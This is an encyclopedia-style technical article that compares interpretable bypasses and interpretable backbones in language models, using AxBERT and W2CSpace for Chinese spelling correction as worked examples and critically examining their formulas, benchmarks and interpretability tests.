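# Interpretable bypasses and interpretable backbones in language models

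## Two ways to add readable knowledge to a language model

Interpretable bypasses and interpretable backbones are two designs for making a language model easier to understand. A language model computes with long lists of numbers that mean nothing individually to a person. In both designs, researchers add a component whose units a person can name, such as a network of word associations, a set of entity types, a list of concepts or a logical rule. A bypass influences a model that could predict without it, whereas a backbone produces the prediction itself, so the output depends on the readable units. Wang and Xie (2023) drew this distinction for language models in *Constructing Word-Context-Coupled Space Aligned with Associative Knowledge Relations for Interpretable Language Modeling*. They wrote that a bypass keeps the model's performance but generalises poorly, while a backbone explains more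 but predicts less well.

### How a pre-trained language model works

Many of these systems start from BERT, which Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google published in 2019, or from a model of the same type. BERT is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. To process a restaurant review such as "great food, slow service", a program first splits the text into words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up an embedding for each piece, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the piece. At this stage "slow" has the same embedding whether it describes a waiter or a river.

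The layers that follow bring in the context, mainly through an operation called attention. For each word, a layer computes a share for every word in the text. The shares are positive and add up to one, and the layer uses them to mix the words' vectors:

new vector for word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector that the layer computes from word j, and aᵢⱼ is the share of word j in the new vector for word i. The layer sets the shares by comparing the words' vectors, and closer matches get larger shares. If the new vector for "slow" is 0.6 from "service", 0.3 from "slow" itself and 0.1 from the rest, it represents slowness of service. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute such mixtures in parallel, and it passes the result through a small network before the next layer. According to Damom, Shormani and colleagues (2026) in *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic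 ambiguity resolution*, the smaller version of AraBERT, an Arabic model based on BERT, has 12 layers, 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger version has 24 layers, 16 heads and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The vectors between input and output are the model's intermediate features.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, a program hides some of the words in a large body of unlabelled text (tens of gigabytes, for AraBERT) and adjusts the weights until the model predicts them well from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task. An engineer adds a classifier on top, often a single layer that multiplies the final vector by a table of weights to get one score per possible answer. Training then continues on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative, and usually changes the layers underneath as well as the classifier.

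Damom and colleagues fine-tuned AraBERT to disambiguate phrases with two possible grammatical structures, like "French history teacher" in English. Rules from linguistic theory generate the two readings, and the model picks one. They call this selection process interpretable. That is true of the options, since a person can inspect both, but the choice between them still comes from AraBERT's unnamed vectors. Adding readable material to a system does not by itself make its decisions readable, and much of the disagreement about bypasses and backbones is about this difference.

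### Explaining a finished model, or building the explanation in

Researchers can analyse a trained model from outside without changing it, which is called post-hoc explanation. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, repeatedly alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. For the restaurant review, they might show that "slow" lowered the score by a certain amount. Other methods train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in the model's intermediate features. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, object that such tools approximate the model instead of showing its own computation. For example, a probe can find information in the features that the model never uses. They grant that experiments which alter an internal component and record the effect on the output are more faithful, but they say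 the findings are so fine-grained that it is hard to combine them into an account of the whole model.

Post-hoc methods are still useful. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark in the corner of the picture, a kind of flaw that explanation methods often reveal. But the survey also warns that nobody can be sure a post-hoc explanation is faithful to the model, and that adding comprehensible knowledge to the explanation does not change this.

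The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) require such a network to produce an explanation with each prediction and to allow all its parts to be trained together. They classify these networks by the form of the explanation, which may be the contributions of input features, transparent functions, named concepts, prototypes (typical cases with which the model compares the input) or logical rules. They also caution that, without further constraints, the values in a separate explanation structure may encode accidental correlations and mean something other than what their labels suggest.

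### Wang and Xie's division and where it came from

Wang and Xie consider it impossible to explain an unmodified opaque model with complete faithfulness, so they study methods that build readable knowledge into the model. They describe two structures. The first is an opaque backbone with an interpretable bypass, where the added knowledge regulates an embedding or an intermediate feature. The opaque network stays intact and keeps its performance, which they give as the main reason researchers choose bypasses for very large models. The second is a transparent backbone, where the readable part serves as the word embedding, an intermediate feature or the classifier. They argue that this gives better explanations, but that existing models of this kind cannot match the performance of the most advanced language models. Their own system, W2CSpace, classifies a text by its distance to clusters of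 contexts, and they present it as a transparent backbone that avoids this loss of performance.

Wang and Xie argue against the bypass on the grounds that the added knowledge cannot decisively change the structure of the opaque network, so the decision process stays opaque, which harms generalisation and ties each method to specific tasks. The last step is doubtful. Opaque models can transfer very well, and BERT became popular because one pre-trained network served so many tasks. Wang and Xie cite no measurement of transfer. A more charitable reading is that the methods are tied to specific tasks because the knowledge itself is narrow. A table of similar-sounding Chinese characters helps with spelling and little else, but a backbone made from the same table would be just as limited.

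The survey by Beckh and colleagues does not contain the division between bypasses and backbones that Wang and Xie credit to it. It sorts the literature by whether knowledge enters the machine-learning pipeline, enters the explanation method, or is drawn from explanations and fed back into the next round of training. Within the pipeline, knowledge can enter through the training data, the architecture, the learning algorithm (mostly through an added penalty) or a plausibility check on the finished output. These categories don't correspond to Wang and Xie's, since a change of architecture can produce either a bypass or a backbone. The survey comes closest to their idea when it briefly distinguishes inherently interpretable models, interpretable components and black boxes, a distinction Beckh and colleagues call rather broad.

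The survey doesn't support the two claims about cost either. Its reviewers found that many papers never measured the quality of their explanations, and that the rest had no common measure. They concluded that it was hard to say whether any way of integrating knowledge was especially effective.

The examples Wang and Xie cite weaken the comparison further. Two of the four works they cite for bypasses concern language. Liu and colleagues (2019) generate conversation using a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which a person can retrace the model's path, and Jang and colleagues (2021) classify text using attention that draws on outside knowledge. Of the other two, Rybakov and colleagues (2020) model gene activity in single cells, and Chen and colleagues (2020) classify images.

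The two methods from outside language also seem misclassified as bypasses, because a bypass should sit beside the main path and their readable parts don't seem to. As Beckh and colleagues describe it, Chen's method replaces a standard layer of an image network with one that aligns the features with concepts such as "aeroplane" and "person". All the data flow through that layer. Rybakov's network splits the variation between cells into components that match known sets of genes, and its output comes from those components.

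All three works that Wang and Xie cite for backbones concern language. Onoe and Durrett (2020) represent entities by their types, Lee and colleagues (2022) measure how similar two sentences are, and Kaneko and colleagues (2022) support grammar corrections with examples for language learners. Wang and Xie do not say which of the three illustrates which position in the model. None of these works compares a bypass with a backbone on the same task, which would be needed to support the claims about cost.

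### The two designs as formulas

Write x for the text, h for the opaque features that a model such as BERT computes from it, and k for the added knowledge. A bypass then has the form

prediction = f(h, k)

where f is whatever turns its inputs into an answer. In a variant, the knowledge acts only during training, through an extra term in the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

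loss = prediction error + λ × distance(h, k)

λ sets how strongly training pushes the features to match the knowledge. After training, the model discards k and predicts with f(h) alone. A penalty can also target the parts of the input a model relies on. Beckh and colleagues describe how Rieger and colleagues (2020) penalised a skin-cancer classifier for relying on coloured patches that lay beside the lesions in only one class of images. Expert knowledge corrected that model but gave it no readable unit to inspect when it makes a prediction.

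A backbone has the form

prediction = f(c(x))

where c(x) stands for the readable units. The opaque features do not appear as a separate input to f.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the readable part scores our restaurant review +1 for food and −1 for service, and that a total above zero means a positive verdict. In the bypass design, the opaque model on its own arrives at −1.2, and the bypass adds 0.3 times the service score:

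−1.2 + 0.3 × (−1) = −1.5

Without the knowledge, the total is −1.2, which gives the same verdict. Changing the service score from −1 to +1 brings the total to −0.9, which is still negative. The score would have to exceed 4 to make the verdict positive, but the scale stops at 1. "Negative because of the service" would therefore be a poor description of the calculation, even though it fairly describes the review.

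In the backbone design, the verdict comes from the readable scores alone:

1.0 × food + 1.5 × service = 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5

Changing the service score to +1 makes the total +2.5, which reverses the verdict. If both scores were deleted, the total would have no inputs, so every review would get the same verdict.

Real systems don't fit neatly into these two categories. To place one, it helps to ask whether the model still predicts after someone deletes the readable part, and whether information can get around that part.

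| Design | Formula at prediction | Still predicts without the readable part? | Can information get around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass active at prediction | f(h, k) | Yes | Yes, through h |
| Bypass active only in training | f(h) | Yes; nothing remains to delete | Yes, all of it |
| Backbone | f(c(x)) | No | Only inside the units themselves |
| Backbone with an unnamed side channel z | f(c, z) | Depends on how much f relies on z | Yes, through z |

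The entry "inside the units themselves" refers to leakage, information that a unit carries beyond its name. Suppose the encoder, the network that produces the scores, scores service at −1.00 when the waiter was rude and −0.97 when the kitchen was closed. A flexible enough f could learn to treat the two cases differently, although the unit is labeled only "service". Changing a unit by hand and watching the output (an intervention) shows that the unit affects the output, but not that its meaning matches its name.

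Most interpretable backbones also depend on an opaque part. Usually an encoder such as BERT computes features h(x) from the text, and a second trained function g turns them into named units, so c(x) = g(h(x)). Ji and colleagues' general formula for feature contributions has this structure, since it applies readable coefficients to features that another function has already extracted from the raw input. In the restaurant example, a person could see that service scored −1 and how heavily that score counted, but not why the encoder produced that score. Wang and Xie concede that parts of W2CSpace remain a black box. Ji and colleagues use "backbone" differently, to mean the feature extractor, which is often the opaque part that Wang and Xie's readable backbone depends on.

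### Causal necessity, and injective and federative models

Gao and colleagues instead base their main distinction, between post-hoc and intrinsic (built-in) interpretability, on what they call causal necessity. A method is intrinsic if its readable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Their survey covers more than added knowledge. Of its five design principles, only concept alignment is chiefly about matching units to human concepts. The others are transparent functions, separable representations, explicit modules and sparsity (few active connections), and a model can have any of these without units that someone named in advance.

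Hybrid models are hard to classify because they let information flow around the readable units to protect performance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this but count them as intrinsic, describing them as designs that give up some structural fidelity for greater capability. They write such a model as y = f(c, z), where c is the explicit concepts and z is the uncontrolled features. The formula for a bypass is the same except for the letters. Adding a side channel to a strict concept bottleneck (a layer of named concepts from which the model must predict) therefore produces the same arrangement as adding knowledge to BERT.

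The two designs differ in how much each input affects the output, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose the restaurant backbone also has a side channel, z. If z contributes −1.2, the total is −1.7, and setting service to +1 raises it to +1.3, which reverses the verdict. If z contributes −3, the total is −3.5, and the same change raises it only to −0.5. The architecture is the same in both cases, but the readable part controls the verdict only in the first. Under a loose reading, even the plain bypass would pass the test of causal necessity, because its output moved from −1.5 to −0.9. The distinction therefore depends on the phrase "critical path", and for a hybrid, someone has to measure whether the readable units are critical. Some designers try to make them critical during training by rewarding reliance on the concepts and removing concept-related information from the side channel.

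Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about the performance of interpretable models than Wang and Xie were three years earlier. They describe the severe loss of performance in transparent models as largely historical and argue that interpretability and performance can coexist. However, they note that most intrinsically interpretable architectures have been tested only at small or moderate scale, and that the constraints may still limit what a model can express or how well it generalises. They therefore associate the risk to generalisation with built-in designs, whereas Wang and Xie associated it with the bypass.

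Some evidence on that point comes from *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (Lappin, 2025), which sorts systems that combine neural networks with symbols and rules into injective and federative ones. An injective model incorporates symbolic content into the neural network through its architecture, its training data, or training to imitate a symbolic system's output. In a federative model, the neural network and the symbolic system each work in their own way, and an interface passes results from one to the other. Lappin is mainly concerned with which arrangement performs better and treats transparency as a secondary question.

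Lappin finds that injection improves performance only a little. Bai and colleagues (2021) built the grammatical structure of sentences into the attention of BERT and of RoBERTa, a related model, which raised accuracy by 1% to 2% on most of a standard set of language tasks. Sachan and colleagues (2021) added graphs of grammatical relations to the same two models. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 1% to 2% on test data like the training data. It rose by 2% to 5% on data from a different domain, in a task that involves working out who did what to whom.

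This is some evidence against the claim that bypasses generalise poorly. The injected grammar is a bypass in Wang and Xie's sense, because it adjusts a network that could work without it, and it helped more when the data changed. But the result covers only one task and compares the injected model with the plain model, not with a readable backbone, which might have gained more. Lappin also doubts that injection makes a network more transparent, because the network still uses the non-linear functions that make it hard to follow.

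Lappin reports that federative models get better results from fewer examples, but calls this advantage a conjecture. In the system of Cunnington and colleagues (2023), a neural network labels the contents of an image and a logic program learns rules from the labels. When judging whether sudoku grids were valid, the system needed much less training data than purely neural systems and was less affected when the experimenters rotated the images. Duchnowski and colleagues (2025) had language models translate optimisation puzzles into a form that a conventional solver could handle. This helped GPT-4o considerably, but Llama 3.1 did not do well with the solver. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, is less positive about the puzzle results, because accuracy fell quickly as the puzzles grew and a simple rule of thumb did as well as most of the language-model systems. Both models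 date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do with a solver.

The distinction between injective and federative systems does not match the distinction between bypasses and backbones. Chen's concept layer is injected into the network and lies on its main path. The sudoku system is federative and would pass for a backbone, since it cannot reach a verdict without the rules. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) describes another strictly separate arrangement, but its symbolic layer is not a backbone. A language model writes text as usual, and the symbolic layer then reconstructs the text's grammatical structure. The reconstruction is readable and later symbolic steps can use it, but removing the layer would not change the text, because the model has already written it.

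## AxBERT: a word-association network that adjusts BERT's attention

AxBERT is a Chinese spelling corrector in which a table of character associations adjusts BERT's attention. Wang, Zhu and Xie (2025) describe the system in *AxBERT*, but Wang and Xie had already cited a version of it in 2023, when they used the same kind of table for W2CSpace.

A Chinese spelling corrector replaces the characters it flags as wrong, keeping the sentence the same length. Writers mostly confuse characters that sound or look alike. *SpellGCN* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which 83% of errors involved similar sounds and 48% similar shapes. BERT suits the task because it is pre-trained to predict characters from their context, but a character that fits the context may not be the one the writer meant. In one of the paper's examples, BERT turned a garbled remark about a restaurant's surroundings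 into a fluent one about monthly spending.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence meaning "I plan to travel to France with my friend", in which 朋友 (péngyou, "friend") is misspelled as 朋唷. AxBERT corrects 唷 to 友.

### The associative knowledge network

The readable part is an associative knowledge network, which Li, Xie and Wang (2022) first built from nouns in *An associative knowledge network model for interpretable semantic representation of noun context*. Its unlabelled links record that two words occur near each other, but not whether one is a part, a cause or a kind of the other. Li and colleagues used the network to compute how well each noun fitted its context, and a decision tree (a chain of simple tests) then flagged the nouns that did not fit. Because the tree worked from the network's features, the network was part of a backbone, so this sort of knowledge can be used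 in backbones as well as bypasses. They reported results as good as those of recent neural methods, and in part better.

Wang and colleagues built AxBERT's network from characters in 2,439 Chinese news articles. When two characters occur in the same sentence, their pair's score rises by 1/distance, which is 1 if they are adjacent, 0.5 if one character separates them, and so on. A shrink rate of 0.95 keeps common characters from accumulating enormous scores. The published formula is terse, but it seems to multiply the old score by 0.95 before adding the new amount. A pair that was adjacent once in every sentence would then score 1, 1.95, 2.85 and so on, levelling off at 20. The formula doesn't specify whether a score also shrinks at sentences that lack the pair. If it does, a sentence's contribution falls below 1% of its original value after a hundred more sentences, and the network mostly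 reflects the last few articles.

To process a new sentence, the program looks up every pair of its characters and compares each score with the first character's average in that sentence:

associative score = sigmoid(Aᵢⱼ / average of Aᵢ) − 0.5

Here Aᵢⱼ is the network's score for characters i and j, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a character scores 0, 2 and 4 with three others. The average is 2, the ratios to it are 0, 1 and 2, and the associative scores are 0, 0.231 and 0.381. No pair can reach 0.5. For a sentence of d characters, the associative scores form a d × d table called the associative matrix. A person can look up any pair in the network and change its score.

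### From the network to BERT's attention

The method next summarizes BERT in a form that can be compared with this table. Let E hold the embeddings of the sentence's characters, one per row, and F the vectors that BERT's last layer computes from them. Least squares gives the d × d "transforming matrix" M_T for which M_T × E is closest to F. Each row of M_T approximates one character's final vector as a weighted mixture of the starting embeddings. BERT is not linear, so the fit cannot be exact, and Wang and colleagues give no figure for how close it is.

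The transforming matrix and the associative matrix, M_S, each hold d² numbers, but the numbers mean different things. Wang and colleagues therefore train a "translator matrix", M_F, to convert one into the other. The program writes each table as a single long column and adjusts M_F to reduce

1 − cosine similarity(M_F × M_T, M_S)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they point in unrelated directions. The translator has its own weights, which train alongside the corrector, and it is so large that, for any single sentence, some choice of those weights would make the match perfect. A good match is therefore weak evidence that BERT processes text by association.

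The alignment loss then acts on BERT itself. The program adds up the attention shares from all heads and layers in a table M_A, giving the bottom layer the most weight and the top layer the least. It uses the inverse of the translator to carry the associative matrix back into BERT's terms, and penalises the difference:

L_A = 1 − cosine similarity(M_A, M_F⁻¹ × M_S)

Because of this detour, the loss as written brings in outside knowledge only to the extent that the translation fails. If the translator worked perfectly, M_F × M_T would equal M_S up to a constant factor. M_F⁻¹ × M_S would then equal M_T up to that factor, so the loss would compare BERT's attention with a summary of BERT, and the associations would have no effect.

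The associations affect the model more directly through the weight regulator, which acts while the model corrects a sentence. The regulator compares the attention each character gives and receives with that character's row of the associative matrix, and uses the cosine similarity as the character's weight. Wang and colleagues expect a misspelled character to fit its neighbours badly and get a low weight. The regulator then rescales the attention so that low-weight characters have less influence on the rest of the sentence. With invented numbers, if 唷 supplied 0.4 of the new vector for another character and had a weight of 0.3, its share would fall to 0.12. The rescaling should be strongest in the bottom layers.

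The printed formula does something slightly different. It builds a table of ratios Wᵢ/Wⱼ and multiplies column j by Wⱼ, which leaves Wᵢ in every cell of row i. In the usual layout, row i of an attention table holds the shares that make up character i's new vector, so multiplying that row by Wᵢ would shrink that vector without changing the character's influence on the others. The code may differ from the formula.

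Training minimises both objectives together:

L = λ L_C + (1 − λ) L_A

L_C is the ordinary correction loss, which falls as the model gives the right characters higher probability. Wang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 1.0 and chose 0.8. If the correction loss is 0.5 and the alignment loss is 0.3, the total is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. Wang and colleagues also pre-trained the system with the same losses on correct sentences after replacing 13.5% of the characters at random.

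AxBERT is a bypass because its corrector would still work without the word-association network. If the regulator were switched off and the alignment loss dropped, BERT would still compute a vector for each character and its output layer would still choose a replacement. AxBERT combines the two forms of bypass described earlier, since it uses the word-association knowledge in both the training loss and the calculation at prediction. Wang and colleagues place their work in the same family by citing, in support of their approach, three of the four works that Wang and Xie list as bypasses.

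### Other systems that steer attention

Researchers have used both mechanisms separately. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021) regulated attention directly, with no alignment loss, in *Using Prior Knowledge to Guide BERT's Attention in Semantic Textual Matching Tasks*. Their task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and they took word similarities from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a network. Synonyms get a similarity of 1, other pairs get a value between 0 and 1 based on their distance in WordNet, and words not in WordNet get 0. In BERT's first layer, the program multiplies each raw attention score by this similarity before converting the scores into shares of attention.

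Suppose three words each have a raw score of 2, and their similarities are 1, 0.5 and 0. The adjusted scores are 2, 1 and 0. Ignoring a scaling step, the words' shares of attention change from a third each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the unrelated word loses most but not all of its influence.

Xia and colleagues first checked which knowledge BERT lacked. They enlarged its training data in six ways, and only swapping in synonyms improved its results. Adding the similarities then improved BERT consistently, and most when training data were scarce. Checking first is a sensible way to design a bypass, but AxBERT has no comparable check that BERT doesn't already know which characters occur together. Pre-training to predict hidden characters should already have taught BERT much of this.

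Alignment losses are common in hate-speech detection, where the target is usually a rationale, the words a human annotator marked as the reason for a label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) penalises the squared difference between the model's attention and the marked words, but only for texts that annotators labelled offensive or hateful. *X-MuTeST* (2026) uses a joint loss of the same form as AxBERT's, α × attention loss + (1 − α) × classification loss. In its second training stage, α is 0.6 for Telugu and English and 0.7 for Hindi, compared with 0.2 in AxBERT. These losses compare attention directly with a target that a person can read, without a translator in between. But they leave users nothing to edit at prediction time, whereas AxBERT users can still change the table.

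### Accuracy on the SIGHAN tests

Wang and colleagues tested AxBERT on SIGHAN14 and SIGHAN15, standard sets of 1,062 and 1,100 sentences, about half of which contain errors. They trained it on the matching training sets and about 274,000 sentences with automatically generated errors. They compared it with systems including two that use information about which characters are similar. SpellGCN, by Cheng and colleagues, computes the output layer's vectors from graphs of characters that sound or look alike. In *PLOME*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) pre-trained a model on 162.1 million sentences in which they had replaced characters with similar ones.

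The percentages below, from Wang and colleagues, are for whole sentences, so a correction counts only if it fixes every error in the sentence. Precision is roughly the share of the system's corrections that are right, and recall the share of faulty sentences it repairs.

| System | SIGHAN14 precision | SIGHAN14 recall | SIGHAN14 F1 | SIGHAN15 precision | SIGHAN15 recall | SIGHAN15 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
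| Plain BERT | 81.0 | 62.6 | 70.6 | 83.6 | 72.7 | 77.8 |
| SpellGCN | 63.1 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 72.1 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| PLOME | – | – | – | 75.3 | 79.3 | 77.2 |
| AxBERT | 81.7 | 63.2 | 71.2 | 88.1 | 76.2 | 81.7 |

AxBERT beats plain BERT by 0.6 F1 points on SIGHAN14 and 3.9 on SIGHAN15. On single characters, it beats plain BERT by 2.4 and 1.8 points, but trails SpellGCN slightly on both sets and PLOME by 1.1 points on SIGHAN15. These results are consistent with Wang and Xie's claim that a bypass keeps the performance of the model it is attached to.

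AxBERT's lead over SpellGCN and PLOME is doubtful, because the systems were probably not scored the same way. Cheng and colleagues scored SpellGCN on SIGHAN15 with two programs. A script by earlier researchers gave 75.9, the figure in the table, and the official SIGHAN tool gave 81.3. For PLOME, Liu and colleagues got 77.2 with the script and 82.7 with the official tool. Wang and colleagues quote the lower figure for both systems, but scored AxBERT by comparing its output directly with the reference sentences.

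That comparison seems to give results like the official tool's. Plain BERT's precision is far above its recall in Wang and colleagues' results, and also when Cheng and colleagues score BERT with the official tool (85.5 against 75.8). With the script, its precision is lower than its recall (70.9 against 75.2). If the official figures are the right comparison, PLOME leads AxBERT by a point on SIGHAN15 and SpellGCN leads it by 3.3 points on SIGHAN14. Wang and colleagues attribute AxBERT's high precision to a "cautious" tendency that the associations introduce. Plain BERT shows much the same imbalance without them, although AxBERT's precision on SIGHAN15 is higher.

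The comparison with plain BERT is fairer, since Wang and colleagues trained and scored both models, but BERT's results vary considerably between training runs. Wang and Xie's plain BERT reached 76.3 on SIGHAN15, not 77.8. With the same script and similar training data, Cheng and colleagues got 73.0 and Liu and colleagues got 70.2. A gain of 0.6 is well within that variation. The 3.9-point gain is more substantial, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each model.

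It is also unclear which part of AxBERT produced the gain. The only ablation (a version with parts removed) is plain BERT, which lacks both the alignment loss and the regulator. Wang and colleagues do not say whether plain BERT received the extra pre-training. Results from their search over λ would have helped separate the two parts, because setting λ = 1.0 removes the alignment loss but keeps the regulator. However, they publish only the value of λ they chose.

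The test data have flaws too. Wang and colleagues note that converting SIGHAN from traditional to simplified characters made some sentences partly incorrect. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) reports results on both the original SIGHAN15 and a revised version.

### What the interpretability tests measured

Wang and colleagues measured interpretability in two ways. They first compared each layer's attention with the associative matrix and found what they call an extremely high similarity, especially in the upper layers. They take this as evidence that the attention is readable. But the alignment loss and the regulator affect the upper layers least, so they may contribute little to the similarity there. Measuring plain BERT in the same way would have shown how much of the similarity was already present, but they don't discuss such a measurement.

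In the second test, Wang and colleagues checked whether an editor could make AxBERT leave a character pair alone. They had in mind specialist fields such as medicine, where a pair that looks wrong can be right. They took errors that AxBERT had corrected, multiplied the associative scores of the character pairs involved, and counted how many errors now stayed in the output. The share left uncorrected rose fastest as the multiplier went from 2 to 6 and levelled off at about 78%.

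That is a strong effect for a bypass. In the restaurant example, no permitted change to the service score could reverse the verdict, but here the table reversed most of the decisions it was meant to reverse. In the other 22% of cases, BERT still corrected the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did so because these errors damaged the meaning too badly.

When Wang and colleagues strengthened the link between 朋 and 唷, AxBERT kept the misspelling, as they wanted, but the regulator's weights for both characters fell. This can happen because one very strong link makes a character's row of associations less similar to its attention. Wang and colleagues say a low weight marks a probable error and should help the model correct it, but here it helped preserve one. The most likely explanation is that 朋 is the best clue that 友 should follow, so reducing 朋's weight removed the evidence for the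 correction. That makes the edit less reassuring, because an editor who strengthened the link to record that the characters belong together would get the right output for a different reason. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the edits disturbed other corrections, or whether a table of random associations would have worked as well.

Neither test shows that attention explains a correction. Wang and colleagues concede that attention cannot represent all of BERT, and each layer also carries information forward outside the attention mixture. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) re-implements two systems that align attention with human rationales, but treats attention only as a practical proxy for a model's explanation of itself.

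Whether trained attention is faithful seems to depend on the data. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) found that training on even a few rationales made attention faithful in some cases, but not on MPQA, a collection of texts annotated for opinion. The paper also warned that a model may make its predictions through a pathway separate from attention.

A direct test is to delete what the model attends to and check whether its prediction gets worse. *CAMAL* (2026) did this for images, removing the most attended pixels in order and recording the model's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 39% lower than for an earlier method, so the attended pixels mattered more than those the earlier method picked. When *CAMAL* inserted the pixels instead, the area was 35.3% higher. For AxBERT, the equivalent would be to mask the characters that received the most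 attention when it changed 唷 to 友, and check whether the correction fails more often than after masking other characters.

### Memory, running time and transfer

The translator is the most resource-intensive part of the design. It has d² rows and d² columns. With the 128-token inputs Wang and colleagues used, the full matrix described by the equations has 16,384 × 16,384 entries, or about 268 million. That is more than twice the number of weights in PLOME, which Liu and colleagues put at just over 110 million. Storing the full matrix would take about a gigabyte at four bytes per entry, and doubling the input length would multiply the entries by 16. The alignment loss also needs the translator's inverse, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that one exists.

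Most of this extra computation happens during training, because the regulator uses the associative matrix directly, without the translator. Prediction also takes extra computation. BERT must compute its attention before the regulator can adjust it, so the model seems to process each sentence twice.

The knowledge covers Chinese characters in news text. Wang and colleagues argue that it should transfer better than tables of similar sounds and shapes, and they propose building association networks for other languages and adjusting the scores for medicine, biology and law. Their argument is reasonable because associations between words matter in many tasks, but they tested the method only on spelling correction, using the two SIGHAN sets.

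High scores on SIGHAN may not carry over to those fields. *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (2025) reports that MacBERT, a BERT-type corrector, had an F1 of 0.83 on SIGHAN15 but 0.16 on a legal test set and 0.21 on a medical one. ERNIE, a related model, fell from 0.84 to 0.34 on the legal set and 0.13 on the medical one. A newer corrector built on a language model with four billion weights scored 0.63 on SIGHAN15, but 0.94 and 0.99 on the other two. MacBERT and ERNIE did badly on legal and medical text without an association network, so if AxBERT did equally badly, its bypass would not necessarily be the cause.

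## W2CSpace: classifying text by its distance to context clusters

W2CSpace (Word-Context-Coupled Space) is a classifier that turns each character of a text into a point in a small space and predicts from the distances between those points and a set of clusters. Wang and Xie published it in 2023 and tested it on Chinese spelling correction and sentiment classification, with a separate model for each. It uses the same kind of character-association table as AxBERT, drawn from the same news articles. This makes the two systems the closest thing to a matched comparison of a bypass and a backbone, although they differ in more than design.

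### From BERT's features to a small space

Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and Xie trained a Chinese BERT on the task for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. They then trained a mapping network for three epochs to compress BERT's 768 numbers per character to 50 or 100, which serve as the character's coordinates. The mapping network is convolutional, so it slides small filters along the sentence and combines each character's features with those of its neighbours:

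C = tanh(LN(Convs(F) + Res(F)))

F holds BERT's features, one row per character. Convs applies filters of several widths, and Res is a shortcut that adds the features to the filters' output. LN (layer normalisation) brings the sums to a common scale, and tanh maps them to between −1 and 1. Each row of C gives one character's coordinates. Because BERT's features depend on context, the same character gets different coordinates in different sentences.

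The mapping network learns from two losses added together:

L = average of (cosine distance(cᵢ, cⱼ) − Mᵢⱼ)² + reconstruction error

Here cᵢ and cⱼ are the coordinates of two characters in a sentence, and Mᵢⱼ is their associative score, which AxBERT computes in the same way. The first loss makes the layout of the characters fit the association table more closely. For the second, a reversed copy of the mapping network reconstructs BERT's features from the coordinates, and the loss measures the reconstruction error. Wang and Xie added this loss so that the coordinates keep the information BERT extracted from the text.

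This alignment is much simpler than AxBERT's because it compares distances between characters directly with the table, so it needs no translator matrix with hundreds of millions of entries. But the printed formula seems to have the wrong sign. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so it is 0 for two points in the same direction and grows as they separate. Since associative scores are higher for more closely associated characters, matching the distances to the scores would push associated characters apart.

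In the AxBERT example, one character had associative scores of 0, 0.231 and 0.381 with three others. If the distances matched those scores, the unrelated character (0) would point in the same direction as the first one, and the closest associate (0.381) would be 52 degrees away. Wang and Xie say they want neighbours in the space to have similar meanings, so they may have meant cosine similarity, which would put the unrelated character at 90 degrees and the closest associate at 68. A classifier could learn from either layout, so which one they used can't be determined from the accuracy figures.

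Even with the sign corrected, the fit can't be exact. Each associative score depends on the average for its row, so 朋 can have a higher score with 友 than 友 has with 朋. But the distance between two points is the same in both directions, so the mapping network can at best produce a value in between.

### Clusters, the merge matrix and the classifier

Wang and Xie next group the mapped characters into clusters, which they treat as contexts. They use k-means with between 50 and 3,000 clusters. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats. They reason that people sense the context of a sentence but cannot state it precisely, and that groups of neighbouring characters can stand in for it.

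Choosing k is difficult. Wang and Xie expect too few clusters to give a rough picture of the context and too many to slow the model down. They also consider a large number unlike human judgement, since people cannot distinguish emotions that finely. They therefore add a merge matrix, which training on the task adjusts:

X̄ = M × [x₁, x₂, …, xₖ]

The x's are the original cluster centres, and X̄ contains the adjusted ones. If M weights a cluster at (1, 0) by 0.8 and a cluster at (0, 1) by 0.6, the new centre lies at (0.8, 0.6). Wang and Xie describe this as communication between clusters. However, ordinary matrix multiplication would not produce k new centres with the dimensions they print for M. Those dimensions would fit cell-by-cell multiplication, which rescales each centre's coordinates without mixing clusters.

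The model then computes what Wang and Xie call the context-relative distance, the cosine distance from each character to each adjusted centre:

D = cosine distance(X̄, C)

Suppose a character is at (1, 0) and the centres are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its cosine distances to the centres are 0, 1 and 2. A sentiment classifier might subtract the first distance from the third, which gives a positive score of 2 − 0 = 2. A character at (−1, 0) has distances of 2, 1 and 0 and would score −2.

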